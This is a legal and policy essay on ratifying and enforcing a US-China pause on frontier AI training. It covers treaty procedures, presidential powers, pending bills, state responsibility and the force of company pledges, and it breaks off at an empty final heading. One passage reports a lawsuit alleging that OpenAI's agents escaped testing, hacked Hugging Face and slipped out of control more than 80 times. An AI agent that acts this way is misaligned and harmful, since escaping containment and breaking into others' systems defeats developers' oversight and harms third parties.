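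The later stages were much slower. Parliament consented on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Council of the EU concluded the Convention on 21 April, and the Union ratified it on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The 20 months between signature and ratification were more than three times the length of the example pause. This delay is a poor guide to what the Union could do in an emergency, because the Convention did not need to take effect on a particular day and largely overlapped with the AI Act.

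The Convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, as the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reported in September. In late October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the Union had ratified. The Convention will enter into force no sooner than three months after the fifth ratification.

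The Union's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from members of the Council of Europe, because the Union is not a member. Its 27 member states do belong to the Council, but their governments decided that only the Union should join the treaty. For now, the three ratifications would have to come from the 15 signatories that belong to the Council but not to the Union, such as Norway, Ukraine and Britain.

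Portfolio gives two possible reasons for the delay. Ratification can require parliamentary votes, legal reviews and new domestic rules. Governments may also be wary of the conference of parties, which would interpret the Convention and monitor their conduct once the treaty was in force. The site cites Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer who calls the Convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but so far it mainly lets governments show support for a principle. A training cap would be less attractive as a gesture because it would impose costs from the first day.

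### How the Union could join a pause

The European Union would first have to decide whether it could join a pause agreement without its member states. In *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080*, the Council of the European Union concluded that the Union alone had the power to join the Framework Convention because the Convention overlapped so much with the AI Act, but that any future AI agreement would need its own assessment.

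The AI Act would overlap less with a training cap, because the Act mainly covers placing AI systems on the market and using them, while a cap would stop a developer before it had anything to sell. Member states could therefore argue that they had to join alongside the Union, and some would then need votes in their own parliaments. A pause that included military training runs would probably need the member states' consent, since national security remains each state's own responsibility.

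Negotiators might present the pause purely as foreign and security policy to avoid needing Parliament's consent, but the Council would then have to be unanimous, so a single government could block the agreement. If the pause mainly regulated companies, the rules for the internal market would fit it better. Those rules would normally require Parliament's consent and a qualified majority in the Council.

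The quickest route would be for the Council to authorise talks and then adopt one decision on both signature and provisional application. The Swiss Institute of Comparative Law (2016) lists a decision of this kind from July 2016. The Union's institutions have often waited for Parliament's vote before provisionally applying major trade agreements, but Article 218 does not require them to.

The table compares how China and the Union could accept a binding pause.

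| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sign | The premier or foreign minister; a vice-premier with full powers | A person whom the Council has authorised, often a member of the Commission |
| Who must approve | Normally the State Council before signature; the Standing Committee afterwards if the pause needs ratification | The Council before signature and again at conclusion; Parliament before conclusion for many agreements; possibly the member states too |
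| Can a limit apply before final approval? | Unclear if the pause needs ratification, because the 1990 law has no rule on provisional application; otherwise it can start on signature | Yes, if the Council authorises provisional application |

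## How a state's promise reaches AI companies

A pause that has gone through the right procedures binds the governments that agreed to it. AI companies are not parties to it, so they have to stop training only if domestic law requires it. In the Netherlands, some treaty provisions apply to companies directly once the treaty is in force. In Britain, Parliament has to pass a law first. The United States has treaties of both kinds.

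### Treaties that need a statute

American courts apply a treaty directly only if it is self-executing, meaning it operates as domestic law without further legislation. The leading modern case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was awaiting execution in Texas for murder. The police had never told him he could contact Mexico's consulate, although a 1963 treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of about 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but the Texas courts refused.

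The Supreme Court ruled for Texas, six to three. It accepted that the United States was obliged under international law to comply with the International Court of Justice's ruling. But under the UN Charter each member only "undertakes to comply" with such rulings, and the majority read this as a promise that governments would act later, not as an instruction to judges. Texas executed Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of a further order from the international court.

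The example pause has the same weakness. "Neither country will permit" is a promise about what two governments will do, and the text gives no agency the power to enforce it or set a penalty. Even if two-thirds of the Senate approved the text, a court would probably not order a company to obey it.

In the same ruling, the Supreme Court held that if the Senate approves a treaty without clearly giving it domestic effect, the Senate implicitly prohibits the president from giving it that effect alone. The Congressional Research Service considers the ruling's significance unclear outside that situation. Negotiators could write a treaty that applies directly to companies, but lawyers generally agree that criminal penalties would still need a statute. An agreement approved by both houses of Congress avoids this problem because the law approving it can contain the ban.

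### Truman and the steel mills

A president might try to order the companies to stop without waiting for Congress. President Harry Truman acted without Congress in April 1952, during the Korean War, when a steelworkers' strike was about to begin. He ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running because the armed forces needed the steel.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. Congress had considered giving presidents this power in 1947 and decided against it. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, which the government admitted it had not met. One of them was the Defense Production Act, which might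 still be used to stop a training run.

A president ordering AI companies to halt would be in a slightly better position than Truman. Congress has not rejected a power to stop AI training, so the order might fall into the uncertain middle category of Justice Jackson's framework instead of the weakest one. The president would still need legal authority for the order. Courts can also act quickly. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days after Truman's order, and a company that won that fast could resume training with more than four months of a 180-day pause left.

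### Four powers a president already has

Export controls are the most familiar American tool for limiting AI abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government require licences to send chips, software and technical knowledge to other countries, and to transfer them between users within a foreign country. It also covers sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals inside the United States, which could slow a company whose research staff come from many countries. But a company that trains a model in Texas for its own use, on chips it already owns, exports nothing. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the trained parameters of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the rule did not limit the training itself. The Trump administration said that May that it would rescind the rule.

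*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress for stricter chip export controls in the year-end defence bill, but these would not restrict domestic training runs either. The government would struggle to extend the existing law to cover such runs, because since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to interpret statutes for themselves, without deferring to an agency's reading.

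The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 uses much stronger language, allowing the president to "regulate" or "prohibit" the use of property after declaring a national emergency. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and a foreign country or citizen must have an interest in the property. Foreign investors own stakes in several AI companies, so the government could argue that the second condition is met. The first condition is awkward for a pause with China, because the president would have to name a foreign threat that justified stopping American companies just as the main foreign rival had agreed to stop too.

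The main recent ruling on the Act is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had relied on the Act's power to "regulate" imports to impose tariffs on goods from almost every trading partner. The court held six to three that the Act does not authorize tariffs, largely because taxation is a separate power that the Constitution gives to Congress. The law firm Paul, Weiss summarizes the ruling in *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*.

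A government lawyer could find some comfort in this, because a training halt is a prohibition rather than a tax, and the Act was written for prohibitions. The dissent, quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, pointed out that nobody in the case disputed the president's power to impose quotas or total embargoes on imports.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the words Trump relied on "cannot bear such weight" and that no earlier president had read them that way, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). No president has used the Act to stop an American company's research at home either. Roberts and two other justices also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, which requires Congress to be clear when it gives the president a decision of vast economic importance. Halting frontier AI would surely be such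 a decision. This court seems unlikely to find that power in an Act about foreign property, unless the order targeted a particular foreign investor or customer.

The Defense Production Act suits domestic industry better. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work and "allocate" materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. Congress must renew most of the Act periodically, so the government would first need to check that the relevant part was in force. The government could then require a data centre to run defence work first, which would leave fewer chips for training.

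It is much less certain that the president could order chips to stand idle. There is a wartime precedent from 1942, when the War Production Board used a similarly worded allocation power to close gold mines. In 1958 the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners no compensation. But the board wanted to move the miners and their equipment to work that mattered more to the war, such as mining copper, whereas an AI pause would leave the chips unused. "Allocate" is also a general verb, like "regulate", and after the tariff ruling a court might be reluctant to interpret it as authorizing a halt.

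The Act's power to demand information from industry would be easier to use. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such reports would show the government that a run was under way but would not stop it. Another part of the Act can shield agreements among companies from competition law.

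Government contracts are the last option. An agency could require companies that sell it AI services to forgo large training runs for 180 days, and a company that broke this term could lose its contract. But a company can refuse the work, and the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four leading developers were worth at most $200 million each. Courts have also limited how far presidents can use contracts to regulate companies. When Biden required federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19, three appeals courts found that he had probably exceeded his authority under a statute meant to make government purchasing economical and efficient. Halting a contractor's private research would be further from that purpose than requiring vaccination.

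The current administration has relied on persuasion. The accord that six company heads signed with Trump in September is voluntary and largely concerns measures such as safety audits, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Such an accord can work while every company agrees, but it gives the president no way to compel a company that doesn't.

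### A ban based only on the president's agreement

Suppose the president signs the example pause as a sole executive agreement, cites no statute and orders every US company to comply. A company that sued would argue that the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, and that a president cannot gain that power by making a promise to China. Bush's memorandum failed in *Medellín* even though the Senate had approved the treaties behind it, whereas here neither house would have voted on anything.

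The government's best reply is that sole executive agreements can change what private parties are entitled to in American courts. When President Franklin Roosevelt recognised the Soviet government in 1933, he also took over its claims to Russian assets in the United States. The Senate never voted on the arrangement, but the Supreme Court enforced it in 1937 and again in 1942, overriding New York law. In *Dames & Moore* (1981), the court let President Reagan suspend private lawsuits against Iran to carry out an agreement that President Carter had made. The government would add that the pause is short and that China is giving up the same thing.

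This reply is respectable, but the company would probably win. The Roosevelt and Carter agreements settled claims and disputes over property involving foreign governments, while a training ban would be ordinary regulation of how American companies run their own laboratories. In *Medellín* the court described the claims cases as covering "a narrow set of circumstances". A sensible government would declare an emergency and cite IEEPA and the Defense Production Act as well as the agreement, so that it could claim at least partial support from Congress, as Carter and Reagan did over Iran.

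### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would give the government clearer powers. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December 2026.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary halt training. Under section 8, the secretary could suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the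 facts at that time. A 180-day halt would therefore need at least one renewal. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, or about $1.2 billion over a 116-day run, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

This power would be poorly suited to the example pause. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines catastrophic risk by harm, as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain types. Because the pause is defined by computing operations, a company could exceed 10^27 operations without the secretary being able to show that its partly trained model was about to hurt anyone. Each order must also name a developer and a model, so the secretary would have to make a separate case against each company.

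The July text could even make a pause harder to enforce. It would bar anyone in the federal government, "including the President", from using any other means to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the president justified the pause by citing such a risk, an order under IEEPA would be unenforceable, and the company could sue. An order based on the need to keep a promise to China might escape the clause if a court believed this was the real reason.

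Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have overridden stronger state laws, but the version she summarized in November would leave them in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, so a developer could apparently keep training while it waited. The bill would therefore support a halt to deployment better than the halt to training in the example pause.

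The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, comes closest to what a pause needs. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that tests models, require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Computing power is an input, so this wording seems to allow a cap like the one in the example pause. It could also allow the Center to slow development without halting it.

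Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, three times the length of the example pause. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. But *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes these powers as "targeted", for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Until the rest of the act took effect, the government would have the same difficulty as under the FRONTIER Act.

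The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast reports that the act would cover systems offered to third parties, so it would probably not cover a model still in training. The Sanders-Casar bill would prohibit training above a fixed number of operations. This makes it the closest match to an interim pause, though its pause would begin and end on the bill's own schedule.

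Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That leaves them four short of the 60 votes that usually end debate in the Senate, and far short of the two-thirds in each house needed to override a veto. In September Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). But a president who had just signed a pause with China would presumably want the power to enforce it. Congress could then pass a law much shorter than any of these bills that forbids training above the agreed limit for as long as an agreement with China is in force.

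### European and Chinese powers over developers

The European Commission already has direct powers over the largest models. Under the AI Act, the Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundredth of the limit in the example pause. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. It must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

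Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This gives the Commission more standing authority over models on the market than any US agency has. But the Act does not apply to research and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could keep a French company's new model off the European market while the company continued training it. The Union would need a new law to stop the training. The European Parliament and the Council would normally both have to pass that law, unless it was adopted under emergency powers.

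China's published rules have a similar gap. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, but exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public. Many providers must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and regulators can order a provider to suspend its service.

The Chinese government has other means of control, though. Officials approve large data centres and their energy use, and the state owns the main telecoms companies, which also rent out computing power. Regulators often give companies instructions without issuing a formal rule. In 2025, the Financial Times reported, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. A Chinese company told to stop training could in theory sue, but at great commercial and political risk. China could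 therefore probably stop a training run within days, long before an American court settled whether the president could do the same. Chinese negotiators may find it hard to believe that the US government lacks a power their own uses so easily.

### When a company's training run becomes a state's breach

If a company keeps training AI models during a binding pause, its country has not automatically broken its promise. International law treats the acts of a state's own organs, such as ministries, armed forces and courts, as acts of the state. Under rules the International Law Commission completed in 2001, a private company's conduct counts as the state's only in limited situations, mainly when the company exercises public powers under the state's law, acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or does something the state later adopts as its own.

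The threshold for control is high. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. The court did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because it had not had "effective control" of the operations in which they were committed. Funding an AI company would likewise not make every training run an act of the state. State ownership would not be enough either, so China would not automatically be responsible for a training run by a state-owned company.

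A government can become responsible for private conduct by endorsing it, as Iran did during the Tehran hostage crisis. The International Court of Justice did not treat the militants' initial seizure of the US embassy in November 1979 as Iran's act, though it found that Iran had broken its own duty to protect the embassy. Ayatollah Khomeini then endorsed the occupation and ordered it to continue, and from that point the court treated the militants as acting for the state. A president who praised a forbidden training run as a national achievement and promised to protect it would similarly risk making the run the state's own act.

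China could complain that the US government failed to stop an American company's training run, so it usually would not need to show that the run itself was an act of the United States. The strength of that complaint would depend on the wording of the promise.

If the United States promised that "no training run above the limit shall take place", it would break that promise as soon as such a run took place, however hard officials had tried to prevent it. A promise to use "best efforts" would require only serious attempts. In 2011 an international tribunal interpreted states' duty to "ensure" that companies mining the deep seabed follow the rules. It held that a state must do its utmost, including by passing suitable laws, but is not responsible for every violation. The United States could meet a duty like this, at least for a while, by asking Congress for a law and pressing any company training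 above the limit to stop.

"Will not permit" lies between these. A government does not permit something it did not know about and could not reasonably have discovered. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that damaged two British warships in its waters. Nobody proved who laid them, but Albania must have known they were there and gave no warning. A run on 100,000 chips uses more than 100 megawatts of electricity, so a government that had promised to watch for such runs could not plausibly overlook one for long. Once it knew, it would have to stop the run, and lacking the legal power to do so would be no defence.

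The Chemical Weapons Convention uses nearly the same words. It requires each member not to permit prohibited activity in any place under its control. It separately requires members to ban such activity by private persons and to pass criminal laws against it. If the example pause included this second duty, the United States would have to acquire the power to stop companies before any of them tried to break the pause.

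### One American company trains on

Suppose the two pages are legally binding, and Congress has passed no law to implement them. On day 10, an American company that never signed the annex begins a run of 10^27 operations on 100,000 chips, which will finish on about day 126. On day 20, Chinese officials learn of the run and ask Washington to stop it.

The run is not an act of the United States, because nobody in the government ordered it. But the United States promised not to permit such runs, and the government now knows about this one. Officials would have a short time to act, perhaps a couple of weeks. If they did nothing, the United States would be in breach.

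Suppose instead that the president declares an emergency on day 25 and orders the company to stop. The company sues, a judge suspends the order while the case continues, and the run finishes on schedule. The United States could tell China that the president had done everything he could. That would be a good answer to a claim under a best-efforts clause, but a weak one under a "will not permit" clause. Courts are organs of the state, so the judge's decision also counts as conduct of the United States, as the Texas courts' decisions did in Medellín's case.

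A state that breaks an obligation must restore the earlier situation as far as possible, so China could ask the United States to have the model deleted or at least kept out of use. The president would also need legal authority to order this, and if he lacked the power to stop the training, he would probably lack the power to have the model deleted.

The same facts would lead to a different outcome in China. If a Chinese company began a training run on day 10, its regulator would probably tell it to stop, and if it refused, the government could probably cut off its computing power. American officials would therefore need to tell their counterparts, before signing, which statute they would use against a company that refused to stop. If they could not name one, the governments could postpone the start of the pause until Congress passed one.

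## When a company's own promise binds it

Where no statute lets a government stop a training run, a company's own promise may be the only restraint on that run. The heads of AI companies made several such promises in 2026. As with states, it matters whether the person who made the promise could commit the company, and whether anyone can enforce the promise.

### What a chief executive may promise

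Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, and Delaware law makes a board of directors responsible for managing a company's business. The board leaves everyday decisions to the chief executive, who can sign supply contracts, hire researchers and choose when a training run begins. Very large or unusual commitments need the board's approval.

The chief executive of Alteon, a drug company, orally promised a large shareholder the right to buy 10% of its next private share offering. In 2002 the Delaware Supreme Court refused to enforce the promise, because state law required board approval and a written document for such a right. No statute has a similar rule for training halts, so whether a chief executive's promise of a halt bound the company would depend on whether the halt was part of the ordinary course of business.

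Management could surely postpone one run for two weeks to fix a fault without the board's approval, but it could not agree to a 180-day halt on its own. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The company also owes $69.8 billion within 12 months on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It could use idle training chips to serve customers, but the board would still have to approve a halt with this much money at stake.

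Outsiders can't see a company's internal limits on an agent's authority, so the rule of apparent authority protects them if they make a reasonable mistake. An agent's promise binds the company if the company's own conduct led others to reasonably believe the agent was authorised. That conduct might be giving someone the title of chief executive or honouring similar promises before. The agent's own assurance is not enough, and a title alone is harder to rely on when the promise is bigger. Officials negotiating a six-month halt should ask for a copy of the board's resolution, just as they would ask a foreign negotiator for full powers.

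A company can also become bound by a promise made without authority if it approves the promise later. The board can approve it by voting, or by learning the facts and then acting as though the promise were the company's own. Amodei, for example, published his September essay about pacing on his personal website, which left some room to argue that only he had made its commitment to outside evaluators. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that "we committed" to stronger outside assessment and announced that the work had begun, which made the commitment hard for the company to disown.

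Two other executives reacted to the essay that day but promised nothing, so their authority to bind their companies doesn't matter here. According to Berkowitz, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward".

### May directors give up profit?

Delaware courts rarely second-guess directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest. A board could defend a pause as good for the company in the long run, since an accident might bring lawsuits, lost customers or harsh regulation. Its defence would be weaker if it admitted that the pause would never benefit shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against the controlling directors of Craigslist, who had adopted a measure against eBay, a minority shareholder, and defended it as a way to protect the site's community spirit. He held that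 directors of an ordinary for-profit company may not adopt a policy that openly aims not to maximise the company's value for shareholders.

No rule sets a maximum length for a pause. Most contracts restrict what a company can do later, and the Delaware Supreme Court has observed that a board that decides to make bricks has less freedom to make bottles. But in 1998 the court struck down a takeover defence at Quickturn, a technology company, that would have stopped a newly elected board from using one of its main powers for six months. A 180-day limit on training is more like an ordinary business contract than the Quickturn provision, because the board would keep all its powers over the rest of the company. It is much more doubtful that a promise never to train a frontier model again would bind a company whose main business is training them.

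Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, which gives their directors more freedom. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in its charter and the interests of people affected by its conduct. An informed and disinterested board that halted training for safety reasons would face little risk from a shareholder lawsuit. It would have the same protection if it decided to end a pause early. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over how directors strike this balance, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

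Who chooses the directors may therefore matter more than what the law requires of them. The Tech Portal reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors, while the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes. Public shareholders can't outvote either group. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's share-offering document that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A pause that the trust wanted but the founders opposed might not last.

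OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the operating company's directors and can remove them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that these directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. A foundation committee can also halt a model's release. That power does not expressly cover training, but the foundation could replace directors who refused to stop a training run.

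### Why a pledge is seldom a contract

Even an authorised promise is usually not a contract unless the company gets something in return. A public pledge can qualify if the company asks people to do something in exchange. In 1893 an English court made the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company pay £100 to a woman who had caught influenza after using its product, because the company had advertised that it would pay that sum to anyone who did. A chief executive who announces a slowdown asks nobody to do anything, so there is no offer to accept.

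Reliance can sometimes make a promise binding when it otherwise would not be. American courts may enforce a promise if the company should have expected someone to act on it, that person did, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. The promise must still be definite.

When General Motors asked a Michigan township for tax relief for its Willow Run plant, a manager said the investment would keep people employed there, given "favorable market demand". The company later decided to move the production to Texas. In February 1993 a judge ordered it to keep the production at Willow Run, but an appeals court reversed the order that August, holding that a company's hopes for a plant are not a promise to keep it open.

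Most AI pledges are no firmer than that. A smaller developer might have a stronger case if it idled its own chips because a larger one had promised in writing to do the same until a fixed date. It could sue for its losses. A court could also order the larger developer to stop training, but might decide that compensation was enough.

### Deception law and the California suit

A company that breaks a pledge may still have deceived people. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and only the commission can sue under that ban. A pledge is deceptive only if the company made it without intending to keep it, or claims to be keeping it when it isn't. Changing its mind later is not enough.

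In 2011, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of breaking its promises about users' privacy. Facebook settled by accepting an order on its future conduct, which turned a public promise into a legal duty. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. An AI company that settled a deception case could similarly accept a limit on training, which regulators could then enforce.

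States have similar laws. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general, some local prosecutors, and anyone who lost money or property because of a deceptive practice can sue. A court can order the company to stop the practice and return money. Public officials can also collect penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which add up if a company misleads many people. Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

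California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under this law on 16 November 2026. The case arose from the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state also claims that unsafe development and testing made OpenAI a public nuisance, meaning a harm or danger to a considerable number of people.

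Much of the case concerns what OpenAI told the public. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the complaint alleges that the company gave assurances of strict controls and constant oversight during testing while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. The complaint calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, the Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also states that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If the state proves this, it will have good evidence against a claim of constant oversight, but it would still need to show when OpenAI knew of each case and what the company was telling the public at the time.

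OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

The reported allegations against OpenAI do not include breaking a promise to pause. The state wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a judge to order changes, which Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) describes as monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A judge who found a public nuisance could in principle forbid some training until those were in place. That order would be based on the danger of the training, so it would not require an earlier promise.

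Florida sued OpenAI in June and named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The claims include fraudulent misrepresentation, and the state wants an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). A chief executive who makes public promises about safety may therefore have to defend them personally in court.

### Promises to investors

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so investors can now sue over what it told them. People who bought a company's shares can recover their losses from it if its registration statement, the document it files to sell shares, contains a materially false statement. They don't have to prove that the company lied on purpose.

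Anthropic's filing gives them little to rely on. The company warns that it "cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", which is to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity (L.A. Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). It also acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will host outside evaluators but will not pace development unless the rest of the industry does too.

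Amodei was much less guarded on the day the shares began trading. "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", he wrote, for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe, regardless of business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He did not make this promise conditional on what competitors do. Investors suing over a statement outside the offering documents would normally have to show that it was knowingly or recklessly false and that it caused them a loss.

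Courts often treat broad statements of principle as too vague to mislead investors. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned over breaches of an ethics code that he had promoted. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against them because the code was "inherently aspirational". A court could treat an AI company's promise to take "as long as is necessary" the same way. A statement that the company had started no large training run since 1 March would be much easier to prove false.

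Investors may also struggle to prove a loss, because a company that secretly broke a pause might make more money. Its share price would fall only if the discovery frightened customers, staff or regulators. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists Amodei's reputation among its risk factors, so such a fall is at least possible there. The Securities and Exchange Commission can seek penalties without proving that investors lost anything. But these cases compensate investors or punish the company for a false statement, and the court would not order the company to pause.

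### California's SB 53

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, comes closest to making a developer's own safety policy binding. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a tenth of the limit in the example pause. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. No covered developer may make such statements about catastrophic risks from its models. The law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

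Only the attorney general can sue, and the civil penalty is capped at $1 million per violation. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that Attorney General Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws.

If a company wrote a 180-day pause into its framework and then started a large training run during the pause, it would violate SB 53 even if it had never lied about the run. But the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The law also does not expressly authorize courts to order compliance. Attorney General Rob Bonta might argue that a violation is also an unlawful business practice under California's Unfair Competition Law, which would let him seek an injunction.

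A company can escape its promise more easily by changing its framework, which it may do at any time. It must publish a material change, with its reasons, within 30 days, so a developer could drop the pause from its framework and start training before announcing the change or explaining it.

The wording of a framework can also be unclear. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and said the relevant language in its framework was ambiguous, Fortune (2026) reported. State officials would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

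### The evaluators and OpenAI's halt

Amodei's essay proposed three steps but made only one immediate commitment, to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The other two steps, coordination among companies in democracies and then between governments, depend on other companies and on governments. He also argued that US companies should not slow down alone while Chinese laboratories keep advancing, according to The Indian Express.

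Anthropic began carrying out the commitment on 15 October, 33 days after the essay. Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture are off limits.

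These terms are specific enough for a contract, so METR may have a better claim than the public if Anthropic stops honouring them. Otherwise, Anthropic's management could presumably end the arrangement without asking anyone outside the company. The evaluators could not stop a training run, but they might notice one, which would make it risky for Anthropic to falsely claim to be pausing.

Altman responded to the essay within hours. He called the evaluators "a great idea", wrote that "we will do the same", and promised more details soon (TheWrap). The promise is definite, but he gave no date and named no evaluator. OpenAI has since announced that it will let third parties evaluate its models, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, though that could mean much less than employee-like access. Altman could probably change the plan easily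 unless OpenAI's board has adopted it or an evaluator has signed a contract.

OpenAI has stopped training once. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause, but it doesn't specify how long the pause lasted or which models it covered. OpenAI had not promised to stay paused, so it broke no commitment when it resumed. Still, the pause shows that a company can decide on its own to stop when something alarms it enough.

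### How Anthropic's pause promise changed

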